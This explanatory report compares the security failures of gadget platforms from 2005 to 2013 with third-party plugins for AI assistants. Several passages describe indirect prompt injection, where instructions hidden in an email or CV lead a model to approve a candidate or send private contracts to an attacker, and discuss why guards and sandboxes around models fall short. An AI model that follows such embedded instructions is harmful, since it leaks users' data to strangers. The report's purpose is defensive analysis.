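# Desktop gadget security failures as a precedent for third-party plugins in AI assistants

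## What gadgets were and what AI plugins are

A gadget was a small program, written mostly in the languages of web pages, that ran inside a personal home page or on a computer's desktop and did one simple job, such as telling the time or listing new email. Google and Microsoft ran well-known gadget platforms between 2005 and 2013 and let outside developers write for them. Security researchers, and eventually Microsoft, concluded that gadgets could expose the private data around them. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude now accept plugins from outside developers, which let an assistant read a user's files, search a company's records or send messages. As with gadgets, the security question is what a stranger's component can reach once a user has let it in. The history of gadgets can help answer this question only if the two kinds of platform fail in the same way. One large reason to doubt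 that they do is that, in an AI assistant, a language model sits between the plugins and chooses what to do.

### Three gadget platforms

Google's web gadgets were boxes that users chose to add to a personalised version of the Google home page, which the company opened in May 2005 and renamed iGoogle in April 2007. Each gadget's code ran in the user's browser as part of a page that Google served. Google published the programming interface, so any developer could write a gadget. When it renamed the page, Google also added Gadget Maker, a tool with seven templates for people who could not program, the trade site Datamation reported.

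It is unclear how many people used iGoogle. One count gives 7.1 million users in February 2007. Two months later Marissa Mayer, then Google's vice president for search products, spoke of "tens of millions of users" without saying how they were counted. Both figures could be right if the smaller one covers monthly visitors and the larger one covers everyone who had ever set up a page, but that is a guess. The traffic is consistent with the smaller figure. *Google Gadget ecosystem statistics for March* (Kennedy, 2007) put gadget page views at 960 million a week, or about 135 for each of 7.1 million users. A person with ten gadgets on the page would produce about that many by opening it twice a day, if each gadget counts as a view. This estimate is rough because some of the views came from gadgets on blogs. By April 2008 iGoogle accounted for a fifth of all visits to Google's home page.

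The directory listed 4,848 gadgets in April 2007, against 640 for Microsoft's competing start page, Windows Live. Google's own gadgets drew about 60% of the views, leaving roughly 380 million a week for third-party gadgets. The mix of gadgets on a page matters more here than the totals. The fastest-growing gadget in Kennedy's list for March 2007 was a fortune cookie. The same list included a gadget for Microsoft's webmail, and gadgets for Google's online documents and bookmarks were also growing quickly. A home page could therefore show a novelty gadget next to the user's email.

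Google released Google Desktop in October 2004 as a search engine for the user's own computer. It indexed files, email, chats and visited web pages so that the user could search them like the web. The August 2005 version added a sidebar with panels for mail, news and weather, and the May 2006 version added Google Gadgets, which users could keep in the sidebar or drag onto the desktop. Some of these gadgets also worked on iGoogle, but on the desktop they shared a host with an index of much of what the user had written or read, and Google's developer kit let outside programs query that index.

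Microsoft built the third platform, Windows Sidebar, into Windows Vista, which reached consumers in January 2007. Microsoft's *Windows Sidebar* describes a gadget as an application made of HTML and script that presents "a limited set of information or functionality" from other programs or websites. Each gadget came as a single file, a renamed zip archive of web code, which users double-clicked to install. Vista included eleven gadgets, and Microsoft linked to an online gallery where users could find more by other developers. Windows 7 removed the sidebar panel in 2009 and let gadgets sit anywhere on the desktop, though Microsoft's *Introduction to the Gadget Platform* reports no significant change to the security model. Gadgets looked like web pages and used the same languages, but they ran in a Windows process and could do things that a page in a browser could not. For example, one of the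 eleven included gadgets displayed the load on the computer's processor.

All three platforms had closed by the end of 2013, for different reasons. Google's *A fall spring-clean* (2011) announced that Desktop and its gadgets would end on September 14, 2011, because people had moved their data to online services and modern operating systems now had their own search and gadgets. Ten months later, Microsoft (2012) was offering a tool to switch off Windows gadgets. It left them out of Windows 8, and explained on its support site that the platform "has serious vulnerabilities". iGoogle closed last, on November 1, 2013. *Spring cleaning in summer* (Eichner, 2012) gave users sixteen months' notice and said that apps on Chrome and Android had reduced the need for iGoogle. Neither Google announcement gives security as a reason. Only Microsoft's closure is therefore evidence of a security failure,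 and for Google the evidence has to come from the flaws themselves.

### Plugins and the tool call

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. If a user asks it to arrange a meeting, it can only tell them which calendar to open and what to type there. As Granados (2026) puts it in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, "you become its hands". With a plugin, the user no longer has to do this work. In this report, a plugin is any third-party component that gives an AI assistant data or tools, whether its vendor calls it a connector, app, extension, skill or server. The host is the program that runs the plugins and decides what they are allowed to access, as iGoogle and the Windows Sidebar did for gadgets.

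Many plugins now follow one standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic, the maker of Claude, introduced in 2024. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers (2026) counted nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits in July. One programmer's automated builds can fetch the same kit many times a day, so this isn't a count of users, but it does suggest heavy use by developers. Google Cloud and Microsoft both endorsed the July release, so the two companies from the gadget years are now involved in plugins too.

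In the Model Context Protocol, a plugin is called a server, even when it is a small program on the user's own machine. In the protocol documentation's examples, a plugin for reading local files runs on the same computer as the assistant, much as a Windows gadget did, while the plugin for Sentry, a service that tracks software errors, runs on Sentry's computers and connects to the assistant over the network.

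A tool call is a request by a model to run a function. The example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) is a weather lookup, about as harmless as a tool can be, and it goes like this:

1. The host asks the weather plugin which tools it has. The plugin returns one entry, with a name (get_weather), a line of description and the input it needs, which is a city name or a zip code.
2. The user asks about the weather in New York. The host sends the question to the model, together with the descriptions of the available tools.
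3. The model produces a tool call where it would otherwise have produced an answer: a short structured message with the name of the tool and "New York" as the location.
4. The host passes the request to the plugin. The plugin looks up the weather and returns a few words of text: 72°F, partly cloudy.
5. The host adds those words to the conversation and runs the model again, and the model writes a reply for the user.

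The model requests a tool call, and the host carries it out. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The host can therefore inspect or refuse a call before anything happens. The fifth step may not be the last. After reading the weather, the model may produce another tool call, perhaps to look for an indoor restaurant, and the host repeats the process until the model gives an answer or some limit stops it.

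A gadget displayed its output to a person, whereas a plugin sends its output to a model, which reads it in the same conversation as the user's request. The model reads the plugin's description of itself there too. OpenAI's *Function calling* explains that the company inserts tool definitions into the system message, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's words. A plugin's developer therefore supplies text to the model before the user has asked for anything, and more text each time the model calls the tool.

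### Limits on what a component can reach

Gadget hosts and plugin hosts share a set of protections, most of them older than either kind of host. The same-origin policy is the browser rule that a script may read only content from its own origin, meaning the same scheme (http or https), host name and port. A script from a weather site therefore cannot read the user's webmail, even when both are open in the same browser. More broadly, a sandbox is an enforced limit on what a component can read, write or contact. A sandboxed clock can draw its hands on the screen but cannot open the documents folder. Without such a limit, the clock may have full trust, which lets it do whatever the user's own account may do, including deleting the documents folder if the user can.

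Other protections depend on how much access someone chooses to allow. An access scope is the named set of data and actions that a user or administrator grants to a plugin. For example, "read and change my calendar" is a wider scope than "read my calendar." Users commonly grant scopes through OAuth, a sign-in standard. When a scheduling plugin requests calendar access, the user approves the request on the calendar company's own sign-in page, and the plugin receives a token for that scope without getting the password. MCP recommends OAuth for plugins that run remotely.

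A scope should be judged by least privilege, the principle that a component gets only the access its task needs. A weather plugin needs the name of a city, so it should not get the address book. No software enforces this principle by itself, so a host can enforce a scope perfectly and still expose data because the scope was too wide. A sandbox flaw needs a fix from the vendor, but an excessive scope may be exactly what the user agreed to.

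Two more terms describe attacks that work through a program's legitimate access. A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. Indirect prompt injection hides instructions in content that a model reads, such as an email or a web page, so that the model follows them as if they came from its user. An assistant that forwards a private file because of instructions hidden in an incoming email is a confused deputy, even if its sandbox and scopes worked as designed.

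### Fixed code and a host that chooses

Gadget platforms ran code that developers had written in advance. The developer of a stock ticker, for example, specified which address it would contact and what it would do with the reply, and the home page or sidebar ran those instructions. The code could change from one day to the next, and Microsoft warned users that gadgets could "change their behavior at any time". But at any given moment, the code determined what the gadget would do with a given input, and a patient reviewer could have read it.

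An AI plugin is also usually fixed code. A weather lookup, for example, follows the same few instructions on every call. But no developer has written down the order of the calls. As Anthropic describes it, the developer specifies which operations exist, and the model determines when and how to use them. The Model Context Protocol's term for such tools is "model-controlled".

Suppose a user connects a mail plugin and a calendar plugin, and asks the assistant to sort out Thursday's schedule. The model might read the calendar, find an unfamiliar name, search the mail for it, and then write to that person to propose another time. Each result becomes part of the text from which the model produces the next call. The mail plugin's developer may never have heard of the calendar plugin, and the host's developer wrote a general loop that would work equally well for booking a flight. On iGoogle, data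 passed from one gadget to another only if a developer had written code to pass it or had left a security hole. In an AI assistant, the model can pass data between plugins as a normal part of doing what the user asked.

The host still has a point of control because every call goes through it. The protocol's specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call. Judging a call is difficult because nobody planned it, and its cause may be the user's request or a sentence in an email that the model had just read.

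## Three views of what the gadget failures teach

The lesson people draw from desktop gadgets depends on what they think went wrong, and three views are common. Platform owners have tended to hold that a gadget or plugin is software, and that a user who chooses to run it accepts the risk. Many security engineers blame the platforms for giving small programs far more authority than they needed. More recently, some specialists in AI security have argued that old remedies won't be enough, because a language model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data. These views overlap, and Microsoft's current advice to programmers includes elements of all three.

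### Software the user chose to run

Before Windows Vista shipped, Microsoft had to decide whether a gadget was more like a web page or more like a program. In *Sidebar Security*, Brian Teutsch, who managed the Windows Sidebar, explained why the company treated it as a program. A web page stays on a remote server, whereas the user downloads a gadget as a package, approves it after a warning and runs it from the computer's own disk, much like any downloaded application. Teutsch concluded that gadgets should have similar powers to applications. They could use any ActiveX object (a software component that scripts can operate) already on the machine. They could also combine data from different websites, which the same-origin policy prevents web pages from doing. Microsoft allowed this because gadgets are more useful when they can gather data from several places.

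Under the heading "Full trust only", Teutsch explained why Windows gave all gadgets the same full trust, despite the objection that a clock does not need the powers of a word processor. One gadget might only read files, another only fetch data from a website, and another only display some buttons. But gadgets combined these needs in many ways, and Teutsch wrote, "In aggregate, gadgets have the same set of needs as other code."

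This position had merits. A fully trusted gadget had only the user's own permissions, so it could not delete critical system files, and it could not request administrator rights. Companies could block gadgets or allow only approved ones. Microsoft did not require developers to sign their gadgets digitally, because certificates were expensive and few hobbyists had them, so anyone could write for the platform. Teutsch could also have argued that an attacker who can persuade someone to install a gadget can probably persuade them to install an ordinary program, so confining gadgets would not have stopped that attacker. Confinement would, however, have limited the damage from a legitimate gadget with a bug.

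The argument is weak because the combined needs of all gadgets show which permissions a platform must offer, but not which gadgets should have them. A clock might need no permissions, while a notes gadget needs to read one folder and a stock ticker needs to contact one website. If Windows had given each gadget only the access it needed, all three would still have worked. Full trust instead gave all three access to files and the network, so any of them could read a private file and send it to a stranger, which none of them needed to do.

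Teutsch's argument needs the added claim that sorting gadgets by need was impractical. The variety of gadgets does not make it impractical, because permissions can be combined. Two switches, one for files and one for the network, would cover every example Teutsch gave. ActiveX was a harder problem, because a gadget without file access could have used an ActiveX object to open a file. Microsoft would have had to restrict those objects too, and explain each permission to ordinary users. These difficulties may have been good reasons to choose full trust, but Teutsch gave a different reason. Windows could already enforce part of such a system. If a parent limited a child to two websites, a gadget on the child's account could not contact a third. But the limit applied to the whole account, so it could not differ between gadgets.

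Microsoft later put more weight on the user's consent in *Gadgets for Windows Sidebar Security*, which also covers Windows 7. The document moves the point about combined needs into a note. According to the main text, once the user accepts the warning, the gadget runs with "all of the permissions associated with the user's login account".

Consent is also central to what AI companies now tell their users. In February 2026 LayerX, a browser security company, reported a flaw affecting 50 Claude Desktop Extensions, plugins that run on the user's computer without a sandbox, and gave it the highest possible severity score. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, Anthropic declined to fix the flaw because it fell outside the attacks the company designs the product to withstand. Anthropic said that users "explicitly configure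 and grant permissions" to the servers they run locally and should be as careful with these as with any other third-party software.

The Model Context Protocol project's security policy likewise states that a malicious local server can run any code "by virtue of being run", and that the project's developer kits are not meant to protect the host from it. Anyone who runs such a server with reduced privileges is responsible for enforcing that restriction.

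The advice is much the same for plugins that run on someone else's computers. Anthropic tells users of its connector directory to connect only to developers they trust, and notes that it does not control how a third party's server handles their data. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* states that each app's own terms and privacy policy govern the data users share with it. Leaving the choice to users makes sense because they know what they want done and how much they would mind a leak. But they also need to know what a plugin can reach, and a plugin with full trust can reach almost everything they have.

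### More authority than the task needs

Many security engineers assume that someone will eventually install a bad component. In *Securing Frame Communication in Browsers* (2008), Barth, Jackson and Mitchell studied web pages, such as iGoogle, that combined content from several companies. They defined a "gadget attacker" as someone whose malicious gadget an honest site has embedded. They wanted to let sites embed untrusted gadgets safely. Advice to install only trusted gadgets doesn't help once a malicious one is on the page.

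Barth and colleagues used Yelp, the restaurant review site, to show why sites gave away so much authority. Yelp wanted to place its own markers on a Google map, which Google offered either as a script or in a frame that kept it separate from the rest of the page. The frame did not allow the interaction Yelp needed, so Yelp used the script. The script ran in each visitor's browser with all of Yelp's authority, so Google could have altered reviews or stolen customers' information. Barth and colleagues accepted that Google might deserve this trust, but argued that the arrangement "does not scale beyond highly respected gadget providers". They wanted to keep the frame and give it a secure way to exchange messages with the page, so that Yelp could have its markers without handing over control.

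Barth and colleagues saw gadgets as the web's version of the recurring problem of isolating components that nobody fully trusts while still letting them work together. *LLM Platform Security* (2023), a study of the plugins then available for ChatGPT, makes a similar point about AI plugins. It describes malicious and buggy plugins as familiar from many past platforms, and recommends permissions like those on phones and sandboxes like those in browsers.

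*Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) gives the fullest comparison with earlier systems. Multics, a shared computer system of the 1960s, used virtual memory to separate its users. Android assigns each app its own user identity and checks permissions when apps communicate. iOS puts each app in a sandbox, and desktop systems give each program its own memory. ChatGPT's apps, by contrast, all share one conversation, and the platform does not record who wrote each part of it. Wang and colleagues argue that every mature platform put isolation in place before admitting third parties.

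The history supports only a weaker claim, that platforms can function for years with poor isolation and add better isolation later. Windows already kept each program's memory separate when it gave gadgets full trust. Separate memory stops one program from overwriting another, but it doesn't stop either from reading the user's documents. Browsers, as *IsolateGPT* (2024) recounts, began with the same-origin policy and added sandboxes and separate processes after the early protections proved inadequate. This is mildly encouraging for AI assistants, because starting without isolation need not be a permanent mistake.

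Microsoft now offers some of what its gadget platform lacked. In the documentation for VS Code, its code editor, the company warns that local MCP servers "can run arbitrary code on your machine" and advises users to add only those from trusted sources. On macOS and Linux, users can also sandbox a chosen server, which limits it to the file paths and network domains they have permitted. A plugin therefore doesn't have to get all the access that any plugin might need. But users have to turn the sandbox on, and it is not available on Windows. In the documentation's example, the file and network rules are also set outside the entries for individual servers, so sandboxed servers in the same file appear to share them. A server may therefore still get access that only another server needs.

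In *Security & Privacy*, OpenAI asks plugin developers to follow least privilege and get the user's explicit consent. It also isolates the visible part of a plugin by running it in a restricted frame, but code on the developer's server can contact any address that its hosting service allows. A dishonest developer will request whatever access users are likely to grant, so least privilege protects users from that developer only if the host, or the service holding the data, enforces it.

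### A host that confuses data with instructions

Illinois Tech, a university in Chicago, compares connecting an MCP server to installing a new program, but "with the model's finger on the trigger". Teutsch would have recognised the comparison to installing software. But the model's role is new, and some security specialists think it matters more than the plugin's own permissions.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises the public and businesses on computer security, published an influential version of this argument in December 2025. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by the centre's technical director for platforms research, named only as David C, warns web security professionals against treating a new problem as one they already know how to solve.

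SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In an SQL injection attack, someone types part of a command into a text box on a website, such as a search box. If the website pastes that text into its own command, the database may run it, and the attacker may be able to read or change the entire database. Parameterised queries prevent this. The developer sends the database a command with gaps in it and supplies the visitor's text separately to fill them. The database then treats whatever the visitor typed as a value, never as part of the command. This works because databases already handle commands and values differently, so the developer only has to keep them apart.

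A language model does not separate instructions from data. It predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from all the text before it, including the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to check CVs against a job's requirements. A candidate can hide an instruction to approve the CV in its text, and the model may follow it. Developers can train models to give priority to the real instructions, label outside text as data, or scan it for attacks. David C supports such measures as ways to reduce the risk, but argues that they add a distinction the technology does not inherently have, and that there is therefore "a good chance" that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection in the way that developers can fix SQL injection.

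David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can usually fix the flaw that makes ordinary software a confused deputy. David C argues that the weakness will remain in a model, so developers must design the rest of the system to withstand it.

Limits on individual plugins therefore still allow attacks that combine them. Suppose one plugin can only read mail, another can only read a folder of contracts, and a third can only send messages. Each has a perfect sandbox and no more access than it needs, but the model can use all three. If it follows an instruction hidden in an email, it may read a contract and send it to the email's sender, even though each plugin has worked as intended. The model's authority now matches Teutsch's combined set of needs, which no single gadget had.

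A guard that checks everything passing between an AI assistant's plugins can be influenced by the messages it reads. The messages are in ordinary language, so something has to interpret them to judge whether a sentence from a hotel plugin is a harmless remark or a hidden instruction, and in practice that means a model. An operating system's guard avoids this problem because it can check who is sending a message, where it is going and whether the sender has permission, without being influenced by the contents. Wang and colleagues write that with language models, "the act of inspection is indistinguishable from the act of consumption". They conclude that even an ideal design, in which each plugin has its own separate conversation, would leak when results returned to the main one. They cite a proof by Wolf and colleagues that training cannot completely remove a behaviour that a model has any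 chance of producing, because some prompt will bring it out. The proof doesn't show how hard it would be for an attacker to find that prompt.

David C mainly recommends limiting what the system can do, using safeguards that do not depend on a model's judgment. One simple rule, from a discussion between the software developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model should have only the privileges of the person whose text it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no access to the user's contracts, because the stranger has none. This is still least privilege, but it applies to the model and changes with what the model is reading. Engineers who worry about excess authority should find the rule easy to accept. They disagree with David C about whether limiting each plugin separately would be enough.

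The case against relying on old remedies also rests on a historical example, SQL injection. Attackers discovered it in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when SQL was a core part of many websites but most of those sites had not yet protected themselves. About a decade of break-ins led to better defaults, and the attack is now rare on websites. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as developers add models to most applications. This time there may be no equivalent of the parameterised query to stop it. If so, the gadget years are a useful warning about deploying too early, but their technical fixes may not work for AI assistants.

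### Where the views part

When a gadget exposes a user's files because of a programming error, someone can correct the error, and platform owners can reasonably call the gadget faulty, just as they would a crashing application. Engineers who favour least privilege ask why a mistake in a weather display could reach the files at all. One can decide between these views by considering how much harm the same error would have done in a gadget with narrow permissions. If the harm would have been much the same, the gadget was the main problem; if it would have been trivial, the permissions were. David C's argument adds a case with no faulty component, in which a well-written mail plugin correctly delivers a malicious email.

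Another dispute is whether separating components keeps their data apart. Barth and colleagues believed it could if browsers enforced the separation and controlled the messages between components. Yelp and its map needed to exchange only a few kinds of information, so a developer could decide in advance what to allow. An AI assistant, however, has to handle requests that no developer foresaw, and the answers come back as free text. *IsolateGPT* argues for isolating AI apps but acknowledges that natural language is harder to make safe than the defined interfaces of older systems. Separation can still stop one plugin from reading another's files directly, but it is unclear how much that helps once the model has read both plugins' files.

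Consent and review have limits that the vendors themselves describe. Teutsch's users approved a gadget once and could then run it without further warnings. Anthropic tests a connector's tools before labelling it "Verified", but says that this "isn't a security audit" and that the developer can change the tools afterwards. OpenAI explains that ChatGPT's permission settings control when the assistant asks before using an app's access, not what the app can reach. Users also have to judge what a plugin returns, since Microsoft notes in its VS Code security guide that trusting a publisher does not make every tool result safe. For example, a person can have good reason to trust Google's mail service but not everyone who sends them mail. Even with sandboxes and better models, someone still has to decide whether a plugin is worth its risk.

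The views also differ on whether a model can protect its own permissions from misuse. Anthropic tells users that Claude has built-in protections against prompt injection, but that they should stay alert to the risk. Microsoft is blunter about the limits of a developer's instructions to a model: "Instructions guide the model; they aren't an enforcement boundary." If a model resists 99.9% of attacks, and each attempt is independent of the others, an attacker who makes a thousand attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. That failure rate might be acceptable for an assistant that can only suggest restaurants, but not for one that can send out a company's contracts. David C suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

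Finally, isolation can make a platform less useful, and nobody has settled how much usefulness users should give up for it. Teutsch let gadgets combine data from different websites because that made them more useful. ChatGPT's apps share a conversation for a similar reason. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to compare prices from a hotel app and a rewards app, which would be impossible if each app's results had to stay isolated. Roy Paz, the LayerX researcher who reported the flaw in Claude's extensions, called this a "catch-22", since an assistant needs deep access to sensitive data to be productive. He also wanted AI companies to state who is responsible for each part of a system's security. But isolation can also save users trouble. In VS Code, a server in a sandbox can act without asking for approval each time, because Microsoft considers the sandbox a controlled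 environment. That is a good trade if the sandbox blocks the harm that the user would have caught, but not if the harm lies in what the server sends to an address the user has already allowed.

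## Windows gadgets: faulty gadgets or excessive permissions

Every Windows gadget had a manifest, a short file that listed its name, version and icon, along with a required line for permissions. Microsoft's *Gadgets for Windows Sidebar Manifest* gives "Full" as the expected value for that line and lists no alternative, so a developer had no way to request fewer permissions for a clock. When researchers found security flaws in gadgets, Microsoft mostly attributed them to careless programming. But the mistakes were ordinary, and they may have been so dangerous only because every gadget had such broad permissions.

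### Web code with the rights of a local program

Windows displayed gadgets with MSHTML, the engine that drew pages in Internet Explorer. Many of the restrictions on web pages were settings in that engine. Microsoft gave gadgets the same settings as HTML Applications, which are programs written in web code that run outside the browser with the permissions of ordinary software.

The most permissive setting concerned ActiveX components. Developers could mark a component as safe for scripts, meaning that even a hostile web page could do no harm with it, and Internet Explorer normally blocked web pages from using unmarked components. Gadgets could use unmarked components too. Teutsch mentions that gadgets could not download and install new components, but they could already read and write files and start other programs with the ones Windows provided. Another setting let gadgets access data across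 domains.

Internet Explorer 7, which came with Vista, had a new defence called Protected Mode that limited the changes a malicious web page could make to the user's computer. Microsoft did not apply it to gadgets, because their code ran from the local disk. *Gadgets*, a white paper from the British security-testing firm SecureTest, calls Protected Mode a step in the right direction that gadgets turned into "two steps backwards".

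In *Next generation malware*, the security researcher Tim Brown (2007) pointed out that Windows had let users put web content in the taskbar since NT 4.0 in the 1990s, but had always kept that content in a sandbox. With Vista, Microsoft stopped sandboxing web code on the desktop while tightening the restrictions on web code in the browser.

### What User Account Control protected

User Account Control, another new feature of Vista, did place one important limit on gadgets. It separated everyday work from changes to the system itself, and normally held gadgets to a standard user's rights even when the user was an administrator. It also prevented gadgets from deleting critical system files or requesting administrator rights. Blocking such requests was a sensible precaution, since some users would have approved any request.

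SecureTest's white paper describes two weaknesses in this arrangement. If a gadget tried to delete a protected file, the attempt failed without alerting the user. A gadget could not display the prompt for administrator rights itself, but it could start another program that could. Microsoft acknowledges this exception in its documentation. The user would still have had to approve the request, but it would have appeared to come from the other program.

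The larger gap was that the feature was designed to protect Windows, but not the user's documents, from the user's programs. A gadget ran with the permissions of a standard user, so it could open, change and delete that user's letters and photographs. On a family computer, these files are arguably more valuable than Windows, because the owner can reinstall Windows in an afternoon but may have no other copy of the photographs.

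An attacker could also make money without administrator rights, by committing advertising fraud or stealing cookies. Cookies are small files that, among other things, keep a person signed in to websites, so a thief who copies them may be able to get into the person's accounts. Brown suspected that Microsoft had left both crimes out of its risk analysis.

### From a headline to a running program

The central danger of gadgets was that they consisted of web code, so they were open to the same mistakes as web pages. In June 2007, Microsoft security specialists Howard and Ross (2007) warned gadget developers in *Inspect Your Gadget* that these mistakes were "extremely serious" in a gadget.

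A news gadget, for example, downloads a headline from a website, places it inside HTML and passes the result to the engine for display. HTML can hold both text and script, and the engine has to distinguish them. If someone has written part of the headline to look like script, and the gadget has not checked for this, the engine will run that part. Programmers call this cross-site scripting, and it is closely related to SQL injection.

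A script injected into a web page gets the rights of that page. It can read what the user sees on that site and act there in the user's name, which is serious if the site is a bank. But the same-origin policy should keep it away from other sites, and the browser should keep it away from the user's files. A script injected into a gadget got nearly all the rights of the user, because the gadget had them, so it could open documents or start programs. The programmer's mistake was the same in both cases, but the gadget's permissions allowed what security bulletins call remote code execution: a stranger who could write a headline could run software on the reader's computer.

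Howard and Ross told developers to distrust all data from outside the gadget. A gadget should check that a phone number looks like one, and insert text so that the engine can never treat it as script. This applied even to data from reputable sources, because someone could alter unencrypted data on its way to the user. Developers also had to take care with ActiveX components, since the Sidebar ignored the markings that identified safe ones.

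Howard and Ross used a traffic-alert gadget to show why a trustworthy source was not enough. They wrote that "it makes no sense" for the company supplying the alerts to be able to run code on the user's computer. They meant this as a reason to check the alerts before displaying them, but it is at least as good a reason to build a platform on which a traffic gadget cannot start programs. They did not propose that, perhaps because their readers were developers, who could change their own gadgets but not Windows. Their advice was sound, but it required every developer to catch every dangerous piece of text. An enforced limit would still have worked when a developer missed one.

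### The flaws of 2007

The advice came about five months after Vista reached consumers, and Microsoft's own gadgets did not comply with it. In August 2007, Microsoft issued security bulletin MS07-048 to fix flaws in three of the eleven gadgets included with Vista (Microsoft, 2007). Each flaw could let an attacker run code with the user's rights.

| Gadget | What it failed to check | What an attack required | Microsoft's rating |
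|---|---|---|---|
| Feed Headlines | HTML in news items | A subscription to a malicious feed, or to an honest feed that an attacker had taken over | Important |
| Contacts | Contact details during import | A user who had added the gadget and then imported a malicious contact | Moderate |
| Weather | HTML in weather data | Interference with the user's connection, and a click on a malicious link | Moderate |

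The flaw in Feed Headlines was the most serious. Vista ran this gadget by default, and once the user had subscribed to a feed, an attacker only had to publish a new item in it. Careful users could have been attacked too, because an attacker might break into a respectable news site and use its feed. The weather flaw was much harder to exploit. The gadget showed its links only after the user dragged it onto the desktop, and an anonymous attacker could not use the flaw over the internet.

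Microsoft fixed the three gadgets by adding checks on incoming content, and strengthened its Stocks gadget as a precaution. It did not change what gadgets were allowed to do. When it published the bulletin, Microsoft had no reports of attacks on customers.

Aviv Raff, a researcher at the security company Finjan, had reported the flaws in Feed Headlines and Contacts. A month later, in *Next generation malware*, a mailing-list discussion of Brown's paper, Raff (posting as avivra, 2007) complained that Microsoft had "downplayed" them. Raff had described on a blog how a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, could spread through the feed gadget, and asked why Microsoft had not rated that flaw "critical". Brown guessed that the rating was lower because an attacker would get only an ordinary user's rights. If so, Microsoft judged that this limit greatly reduced the harm,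 although the user's own files remained exposed.

Brown was more surprised that "basic input validation flaws" in new code had got through the Security Development Lifecycle, Microsoft's process for finding such problems before release. The flaws also weaken the case for blaming careless developers, because Microsoft had professional programmers and an established review process, and more than a quarter of its bundled gadgets still needed security repairs. The hobbyists it hoped to attract were unlikely to do better.

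Some participants doubted that gadgets had created a new problem. Thierry Zoller asked how a malicious gadget differed from a malicious screensaver, which people had been downloading for years. Roger Grimes argued that it was "always game over anyway" once an attacker had persuaded someone to run an untrusted program. Brown partly agreed, writing that the risks already existed elsewhere in Windows, but thought the greater danger was attackers injecting code into gadgets that users had good reason to trust, as all the demonstrations up to then had done. Grimes's argument does not apply to such attacks, because someone who installed Feed Headlines, or simply left it running, had chosen a Microsoft program and had never agreed to run code written by the author of a headline.

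Brown then asked why full trust was the only option. A gadget's manifest could have declared that the gadget did not need to start programs, would not use ActiveX and would connect only to a named website, and Windows could have enforced those limits. Microsoft often keeps old features so that existing software still works, but Brown saw no such excuse for giving gadgets so much power, because they were new.

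Another participant, Peter Gutmann, had come across the danger at an antivirus conference in 2006, before launch, and said that Microsoft's account of gadget security at the time had not made the design look more trustworthy. Gutmann was amazed that nobody had yet mounted a serious attack. Gutmann thought the likely reason was that few people used Vista, so criminals could earn more from browser attacks that worked on every version of Windows. The absence of serious attacks in 2007 is therefore weak evidence that the gadgets were safe.

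### Blocking one gadget, then all of them

In January 2008, Microsoft (2008) published advisory 943411 and an update that let the Sidebar block individual gadgets that might be vulnerable. The update did not block any gadgets when it came out. Microsoft described it as preparation for future flaws, gave it high priority and sent it out through Automatic Updates.

Microsoft could now stop a gadget from running in an emergency, such as when someone found a security hole in a popular gadget whose developer had disappeared. But someone had to find the hole first, and the Sidebar could only block the gadget entirely or let it run with all its permissions. It still could not let a weather gadget run while keeping it away from the user's documents.

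Microsoft could have added that choice in Windows 7 in 2009. But one of its main aims for gadgets in the new version was to keep Vista's gadgets working, and it told developers that the changes would not break them. Stricter permissions might well have broken them, because many gadgets relied on freedoms that a sandbox would have removed. Brown had observed in 2007 that gadgets had no backward compatibility to preserve, but by 2009 Microsoft had Vista's gadgets to support, and it continued to run gadgets with full trust.

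The platform's last crisis came in the summer of 2012, when the security researchers Shkatov and Kohlenberg (2012) announced a talk titled *We Have You by the Gadgets*. In the abstract, they asked why anyone would send a victim an ordinary program when a gadget would do. They had studied how to create malicious gadgets and misuse legitimate ones. They had also found flaws in gadgets from other developers, which showed that the problem extended beyond Microsoft's own gadgets, where the 2007 flaws had been.

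eWeek's *Microsoft Disables Windows Sidebar, Gadgets Due to Security Risk* reported that Shkatov and Kohlenberg were due to speak at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas on July 26. Microsoft published advisory 2719662 on July 10 and thanked them in it. The advisory describes two kinds of attack: exploiting a flaw in a legitimate gadget, and tricking someone into installing a malicious one. Either way, the attacker would get the user's rights, and could take over the whole computer if the user had logged on as an administrator.

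The warning to administrators can be consistent with Microsoft's earlier assurance that gadgets ran as standard users even on administrator accounts, because that protection had limits. Some people switched off User Account Control, which removed the protection. Even with User Account Control on, a gadget could start another program that asked for greater rights, and the user might agree.

Microsoft recommended that anyone worried about vulnerable or malicious gadgets use its switch-off tool, which disabled every gadget at once. It also gave administrators instructions for doing this by hand. The company classed these measures as workarounds, which block known attacks without correcting the underlying problem. The US government's computer emergency team repeated this point in CISA's *Microsoft Releases a Security Advisory for Windows Sidebar and Gadgets*. Microsoft also closed its online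 gadget gallery the same day.

### What the shutdown proves

In the advisory, Microsoft wrote that the problem arose when gadgets "contain vulnerabilities that can be leveraged by an attacker". The company's blog post of the same day, *Gadgets, certificate housekeeping and the July 2012 bulletins* (2012), likewise said that some gadgets did not follow secure coding practices. Microsoft thus attributed the problem to faults in particular gadgets.

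The advisory recommends disabling all gadgets, which does not fit very well with the diagnosis that only some were faulty. The obvious response to that problem would be to block the faulty ones. Microsoft had been able to block individual gadgets since 2008, but the advisory does not mention this. There were practical reasons to disable them all. Users could get gadgets from many websites, and nobody had examined every one, so any list of vulnerable gadgets would have been incomplete. A list also could not include malicious gadgets that had yet to be written. But an incomplete list was dangerous only because any gadget left off it kept full trust.

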